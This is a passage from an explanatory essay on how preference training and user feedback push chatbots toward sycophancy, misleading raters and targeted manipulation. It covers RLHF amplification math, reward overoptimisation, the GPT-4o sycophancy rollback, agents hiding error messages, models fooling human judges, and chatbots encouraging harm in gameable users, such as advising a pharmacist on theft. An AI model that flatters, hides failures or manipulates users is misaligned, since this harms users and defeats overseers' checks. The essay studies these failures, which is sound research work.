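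When the new opinion rests on facts, someone can check them. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If the person drops their opposition because an assistant told them the site is degraded scrubland, a survey of the site can show whether the assistant misled them.

Another useful test is whether people would have accepted the conclusion just as readily if the reasons for it had been bad. If so, the reasons probably didn't change their minds. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In one study, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another, they seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Users are evidently not passive, but a persuasive false argument would also pass this test, as some did in the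 misconception experiment.

Changes in values are harder to judge, because there may be no fact to check. Suppose the person knows that the forest is healthy, but has come to think that jobs matter more. One test is to show them what the assistant left out, including the best case for the other side and any instruction it had to favour one answer, and then ask again. If their opinion doesn't change, there is more reason to consider it their own. Cheng and colleagues came close to running this test. At the end of the live chat experiment, they revealed that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance and that it was not a real judgement of anyone's behaviour, but participants had already given their ratings.

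## How training enlarges small errors in the signal

In Chatbot Arena, raters choose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time. How often a chatbot trained on such choices agrees with users depends on how hard the developer trains it, and need not be 59%. It may agree slightly more often than it did before training, or almost always.

### From a slight preference to a habit

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has the form that DPO relies on. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

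$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why no policy does better, take the logarithm of this formula, solve for r, and substitute the result into the average reward minus the penalty. For any policy π, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the total is highest when π is π*.

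Suppose a chatbot agrees with mistaken users in 30% of its replies and corrects them in the rest, and agreeable replies receive 0.5 more reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeable reply over the correction 62% of the time.

| KL penalty weight β | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of agreeing | Agreeable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
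| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

Raters preferred the correction 38% of the time, but at β = 0.1 users get it less than 2% of the time. This happens because training favors the replies with the highest reward rather than matching the proportions in which people chose. Even a 52% preference for agreement, a reward gap of 0.08, would raise the share of agreeable replies from 30% to 49% at β = 0.1.

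### When preference training increases sycophancy

In practice, some agreeable replies earn more than others, and so do some corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in general. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let A be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

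$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing replies have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When training is light, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

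Heavier training can reverse the result, because the exponential gives most weight to the few highest-scoring replies. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1. Most agreeing replies get 0, but one in twenty is so persuasive that it gets 4. Corrections have the higher average reward, and light training (β = 2) lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. Heavier training (β = 0.5) instead raises it to 90%. A developer who tried light training first would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. The misconception experiment with Claude 2's reward model showed that such persuasive false replies exist.

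Amplification also depends on the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify in a model that rarely endorses false beliefs. This protection weakens as β falls. With a reward gap of 0.5, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches only 1.6% at β = 1, but 60% at β = 0.1.

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. This differs from how often agreeing replies win. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of correcting replies.

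Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the chatbot's. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a separate language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the output more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

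The reward models therefore scored truthful replies higher on most prompts, and the same training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. The models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so some of the reward gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

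$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing replies}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting replies}}$$

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and agreement stays at 30%. They proved that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They didn't test it, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It requires software that can recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and training could exploit that software's mistakes. It also leaves the original 30% in place.

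They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes a similar suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If this is right, live feedback is especially prone to the bias, since the user nearly always writes the prompt and judges the reply.

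### How true quality rises and then falls

Training can also go wrong when the raters are right but the reward model predicts their judgements imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised chatbots for the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the large model scored the results, treating its score as true quality.

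True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{or} \quad R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The left formula is for picking the best of n replies, and the right one is for reinforcement learning. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them. Each method has its own values of a and b. When a program picks the best of n replies, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Once the gain falls below zero, the chatbot is worse than before training, although the score the developer sees is higher than ever.

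Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 replies, then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It kept the chatbot from going too far past the peak but did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

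*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of replies follow a bell curve, the best possible gain grows roughly as

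$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow with log M. If it grows more slowly, the developer gives up possible gains, and if it grows faster, training starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it justifies about twice the KL divergence but raises the best possible gain by only about 40%.

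Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

These experiments treat the rater's judgement as the truth, so they measure how well training raises F, not V. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any mismatch between raters' choices and what people actually want would do further damage that more comparisons would not prevent.

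### What repeated updates add

Fresh feedback should help a reward model stay accurate as the chatbot changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining both the reward model and a small language model. The reward model's scores moved closer to the simulated rater's with each round, although the gains levelled off after the third. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones.

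Restarting each round of training from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the latest version, a model that had gone past its peak usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

The reweighting formula shows how continuing can also build up a bias. If each round penalises distance only from the previous version, and the reward stays the same, the multipliers accumulate. After k rounds the policy is

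$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With β = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the share of agreeable replies rises from 30% to 41% after one round, then to 54%, 66% and 76% over the next three. After ten rounds it reaches 98%, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. No round adds more than about 12 percentage points, so a developer who compares each version only with the last may not see a problem. If every round restarted from the original policy, the share would stay at 41%.

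Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small language model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly used DPO to make it prefer its latest replies to those of the original model. The trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest version, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. This simulates users who always prefer the newer replies, whereas real users might object once the trait became extreme. Roe and colleagues also didn't test sycophancy in this part of the study.

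Live updates also change who gives the feedback. Suppose half of a chatbot's users choose the agreeable reply 75% of the time and the other half choose it 35% of the time, so it wins 55% of comparisons. An update then makes the chatbot more agreeable, and in each of the next three months 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave. The agreeable reply now wins 62% of comparisons, and the reward gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, although no user's preferences have changed. Starting from 30% agreeable replies, training at β = 0.25 would raise that share to 49% with feedback from the original users, but to 76% with feedback from those who stayed.

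These numbers are invented, but Han and colleagues found that thumbs-downs were linked to lower retention, which suggests that dissatisfied users do leave. The data then lacks the ratings they would have given later.

The users who stay may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people adjust their prompts to suit a model and use it less after seeing it make mistakes. Each model therefore ends up with its own mix of requests. If people learn that a chatbot praises every draft, those who want criticism may take their drafts elsewhere, and the developer will have few chances to find out that anyone wanted criticism.

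Feedback from a live product can go out of date. Reward models for Meta's chatbot characters correctly predicted only 50% to 60% of annotators' choices in later batches of data, where guessing would get 50%. Nie and colleagues concluded that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences. They did not establish why, and updates to the chatbot are only one possible cause.

A fixed source of outside data may limit this kind of drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) presents a theory in which a relatively small amount of real data keeps training stable when language models repeatedly train on their own output. But the theory concerns text, and a chatbot trained on ratings would need a stable source of judgements.

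### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a major product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted combination of rewards for such things as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

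Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreeable replies. With β = 0.1 and a starting share of 30%, training reduces agreeable replies to 0.8%. Now suppose one change shifts the gap by 0.3 towards agreement, and another by 0.2. The larger change alone would raise the share of agreeable replies after training to 14%, and the smaller alone to 5%. With both, the reward favours agreeable replies by 0.1, and their share rises to 54%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, but it tests many adjustments independently before combining them.

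OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users', and the results suggested that people liked it. These tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, which measure much the same thing as the new training signal, so a model that has learned to please raters should do well on them whether or not its advice is good.

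The objections came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model before release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

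OpenAI is sure of what it changed, what its tests showed and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It is less sure of the cause. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The post describes no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct way to measure that reward's effect.

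Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. That would fit the curves Gao and colleagues found, but a reward model that predicted biased ratings perfectly could have done the same damage. Lambert also reports that many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the chat model flattering on purpose, but disagrees. Lambert says leading specialists in model behaviour at several companies were not trying to increase user retention.

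OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to block a release on qualitative evidence is the most relevant, because in April the company had such evidence and released the update anyway.

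### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training may get too much of the blame for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They train it first to imitate good answers and then on preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table averages the three families' scores.

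| What the test counts | Base model | After imitation | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating or indulging the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by only about 2 points during preference training but by almost 12 in the last stage, which didn't involve preferences. Yang and colleagues also looked for internal activity associated with sycophancy. In every family, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly came from the imitation stage. They conclude that developers' choice of training data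 may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't always make models sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence about live feedback. All three families learned from fixed, published datasets, and a reward based on users' ratings could have a stronger bias. The models also have only three to eight billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how sycophantic the leading commercial chatbots of late 2026 are.

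The results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose formula allows preference training to either increase or decrease sycophancy. The formula also implies that a model that is already very agreeable has little room to become more so. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 1, a model that starts at 30% agreement gains 11 percentage points, while one that starts at 80% gains 7.

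## Systems that learn to mislead or change the person who rates them

Agreeing with users exploits opinions they already hold, but a system can also earn better ratings by changing what users see, believe or want. The training algorithm receives only the rating, so it can't distinguish this from doing the task well. A travel assistant gets the same thumbs-up for falsely reporting a booking as for making one, if the user rates it before discovering that the report is false.

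A system can learn to mislead or change its raters without intending to, because training makes well-rated behaviour more likely, whatever earned the rating. If some replies happen to mislead people into giving better ratings, those replies become more common, just as the simulated robot hand came to hover in front of the camera.

### Hiding an error message

Users often rate work they have only partly seen. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web rates the answer without reading the pages it came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the effects of training on such ratings.

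In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The user sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user minds it slightly more than a reported one.

After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver is installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. Suppose the user thinks these two explanations are equally likely and so values the log at −2, the average of −5 and 1.

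| What happened | What the log shows | User's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −2 | −5 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | −2 | 1 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that reports its errors averages 3.5, both in the user's estimate and in reality. An agent that hides them averages 4.5 in the user's estimate but only 3 in reality, so training on the user's judgements favours hiding. Reporting would score better only if the user were more than 83% sure that a log like this meant a hidden failure.

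Lang and colleagues define two faults that such training can produce. Let G be the true value of what happened and G′ the value the user infers from what they can see. The user's overestimate is G′ − G when that is positive, and otherwise zero. The underestimate is G − G′ when that is positive, and otherwise zero. Both definitions compare a policy with the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy increases the average overestimate and looks better to the user.
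- Overjustification means that the policy reduces the average underestimate but is worth less in truth.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. It raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5.

A more suspicious user can cause overjustification instead. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, and the user is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver means a hidden failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but the user would value that log at −4.4. Attempting CUDA and reporting any error averages −2.5, so training favours the attempt over the better choice, even though the attempt will probably fail.

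Lang and colleagues considered cases where the same events always produce the same log, the policy that looks best to the user isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. They proved that the policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

The example assumes that the user's suspicion stays fixed. A user who knew that this agent always attempts CUDA would recognise a missing message as a hidden failure and value the log at −5. The gap between appearance and truth disappears for a user who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Real users can learn some of an agent's habits, but a company that retrains every few hours may change those habits before users learn them.

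Telling the training program what the user could see helps only sometimes. It produced the truly best policy in three of four small simulations. It failed in the hidden-error example with the numbers in the table, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices didn't determine the value of one of those outcomes.

### Wrong answers that people accept

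People can also miss an error when they have all the information they need but not enough time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. They used real people as judges and two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, participants earned more money for correct judgements.

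For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model using a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena choices. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Students in a pilot study had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

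| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs people accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People accepted more answers even though the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments were less accurate than a coin toss.

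The original reading model often made errors that were easy to spot, such as arguing for one answer and then switching to the other. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. But the original program had a clear structure and an obvious bug, which students could find quickly.

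Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The faulty reward therefore seems responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

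The programming result is the least surprising, because the reward was designed to imitate hurried checking. The Chatbot Arena result matters more for live feedback, because members of the public made the choices behind it for their own reasons. However, all the models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and raters had only three minutes for a passage that takes roughly fifteen minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught more errors.

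Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise bad programs. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the model in this experiment.

### Training on simulated users

The model in that experiment had no information about its judges. A chatbot's users tell it about themselves, so training can produce misleading replies tailored to the person who will rate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users in four settings.

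| Setting | What the user brings | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, when the booking tool always fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong |
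| Advice | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead, because the simulated experience was pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so training never reused one. In each round, a second language model played the users talking to the chatbot and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The program labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. It trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings, and then started another round with the new version.

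The chatbot began as Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training that rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme during training. This was not guaranteed, because KTO discovers new behaviour only through random variation in the replies, and harmful replies might have been too rare to learn from. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and gave advice on not getting caught. Training also made Gemma 2 models of three sizes behave more harmfully.

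Williams and colleagues then let one version trained on the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. It rarely described exploiting the user without such an excuse. Training had never rewarded written reasoning, so this habit was a side effect. Written reasoning can be a poor record of how a model reaches its answer, but these examples suggest that a developer who searches it for harmful motives could miss harmful behaviour.

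### When 2% of users are gameable

Most people with a drinking problem would probably not reward a therapist for telling them to drink, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the others didn't. Each user had a short profile with hints that a gameable user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that any other user was independent.

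Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in almost all of those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training would favour this if, for example, gameable users rated encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rated encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
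| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.92 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only a tenth of a point, and 98% of users notice no change.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users in further tests where nothing described them as gullible. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. The chatbot learned to target them faster when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups started with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

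The online post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the training data. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data is about Paris. The planted-upvote experiments support this, since 100 false ratings were still effective among 10,000 ordinary ones.

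Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model changes its answers or feedback to suit the user's stated opinion, and one test for toxic language. Even when all users were gameable, training often had little effect on the scores. With 2% gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. The test questions contained no sign of a gullible user, so the chatbot had no cue to behave differently. In reply to a reader of the post, the researchers guessed that adding such cues would expose much more of the behaviour.

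### Why safety data and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first, mixing in examples from public safety datasets during every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up to 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was.

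The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This helped more but failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. Among the conversations that passed, slightly encouraging replies had better ratings than neutral ones, and the chatbot generalized from this pattern to replies far worse than any it was trained on. By the end of therapy training, the filter was rejecting nearly every conversation. Removing bad examples also removes data that could have taught the chatbot to stop. Some versions of the filter therefore used rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples, but no version was clearly the best across settings.

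In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtler harm. It rejected false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deceptive. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never realise that a remark about the weather had concealed an error.

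### What real users add to the evidence

Language models played all of these users, and the researchers decided what would please them. Real booking tools don't always fail, and harmful experiments don't always turn out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies is enough to produce it.

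That argument addresses the number of gameable users better than the quality of their ratings. A simulated user rates every reply, and the program trains on the clearest cases. Real ratings are rarer and noisier. If users rated 0.6% of replies, as in Cider Chat, a million replies would yield about 6,000 ratings, and 2% of users would supply about 120 of them. A large product could therefore collect enough gameable ratings to matter, but it is unknown whether they would be consistent enough to learn from.

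Repeating the experiment on real users would mean releasing increasingly harmful chatbots to vulnerable people, so evidence from live products is indirect. The GPT-4o update is the closest case, but OpenAI reported general flattery, not the targeting of particular users.

*Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions became more common among user-rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the study doesn't attribute the increase to any particular model. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude more.

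The same study tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so it would not reliably discourage such replies. The study also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 ordinary conversations. A chatbot would therefore often have the cues it needs to single out vulnerable users, though this is not evidence that Claude does so.

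Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, money or health with a model, then made decisions with real stakes. The paper distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, since a model might use such tactics often with little effect.

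Testing a model for manipulation in one task may reveal little about how it behaves in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) ranked leading models by how often they behaved manipulatively in each of five tasks. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in a sales task.

### Whose wants should count

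A system that changes what the user wants and then satisfies the new wish is harder to judge than one that makes a false booking, because in the booking case the user still wants a real one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have caused this change by soothing her worries about her health until she stopped caring. She would then be truly satisfied, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

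Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the person's wants develop differently than they would have without the system.

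Their simplest case is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him is worth −100 to him, but it converts him, and each one after that is worth +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H rounds brings a total of

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2)$$

A system that adds up Bob's reactions therefore gets a higher total by converting him, if it plans at least three rounds ahead. A system that considers only the immediate reaction would leave him alone, but it might still use clickbait, which gets a good reaction at first and loses the user's trust later.

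One could try to remove the incentive by choosing more carefully which of Bob's preferences to count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including the myopic one. The table lists the other seven.

| Whose wants count | Reason to choose them | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Converting Bob pays after three rounds |
| The person's at the end | People often judge their lives better in hindsight | Converting Bob pays at once, because the converted Bob approves of the first video too |
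| The person's at the start | Changing the person can't change the standard | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | They leave room for natural growth | The system can't aim to help anyone grow beyond that, and may still change them |
| The person's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how they develop | This rules out influence | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
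| A set that somebody has picked as the right one | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose for the person |
| All the wants the person could come to have | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

A system that counts only what a person wanted at the start can still change that person, even though this seems like the safest approach. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, which is scored as a loss of 10 in every round, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

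The strictest rule, in the last row of the table, allows an action only if every version of the person would like the system's policy at least as much as having no system at all. For Bob, that rules out everything except leaving him alone. This seems right for conspiracy theories, but the numbers would be the same if the system were a running coach and Bob rated his first run −100, then came to love running and rated each run +100. Many people would want the coach to get him started. A rule based only on the numbers can't allow the coach and forbid the conspiracy theories, so somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate.

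Collecting fresh feedback doesn't solve this problem. Once Bob has come to believe the conspiracy theories, he will tell the developer that he wants more of them, and a reward model trained on his latest ratings will predict this correctly. Frequent retraining keeps a system up to date with what its users want, including any wants the system itself gave them.

People may also have wishes about how they change. Bob might welcome a coach making him love running but object to anyone making him love conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues say their framework can't express such wishes directly, and suggest extending it to let people evaluate a change from one set of wants to another. Alice expressed such a wish when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. If she gives the burger a thumbs-up, the rating won't include that earlier instruction, so a developer who wanted to respect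 it would have to record it separately.

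## Rewarding each action by an overseer's judgement of it

A system can gain reward by hiding an error message only if the reward depends on what the user sees afterwards. A developer could remove this incentive by basing the reward on an overseer's judgement of each action before it takes effect. The overseer is a person, possibly helped by software.

### Approval-directed agents

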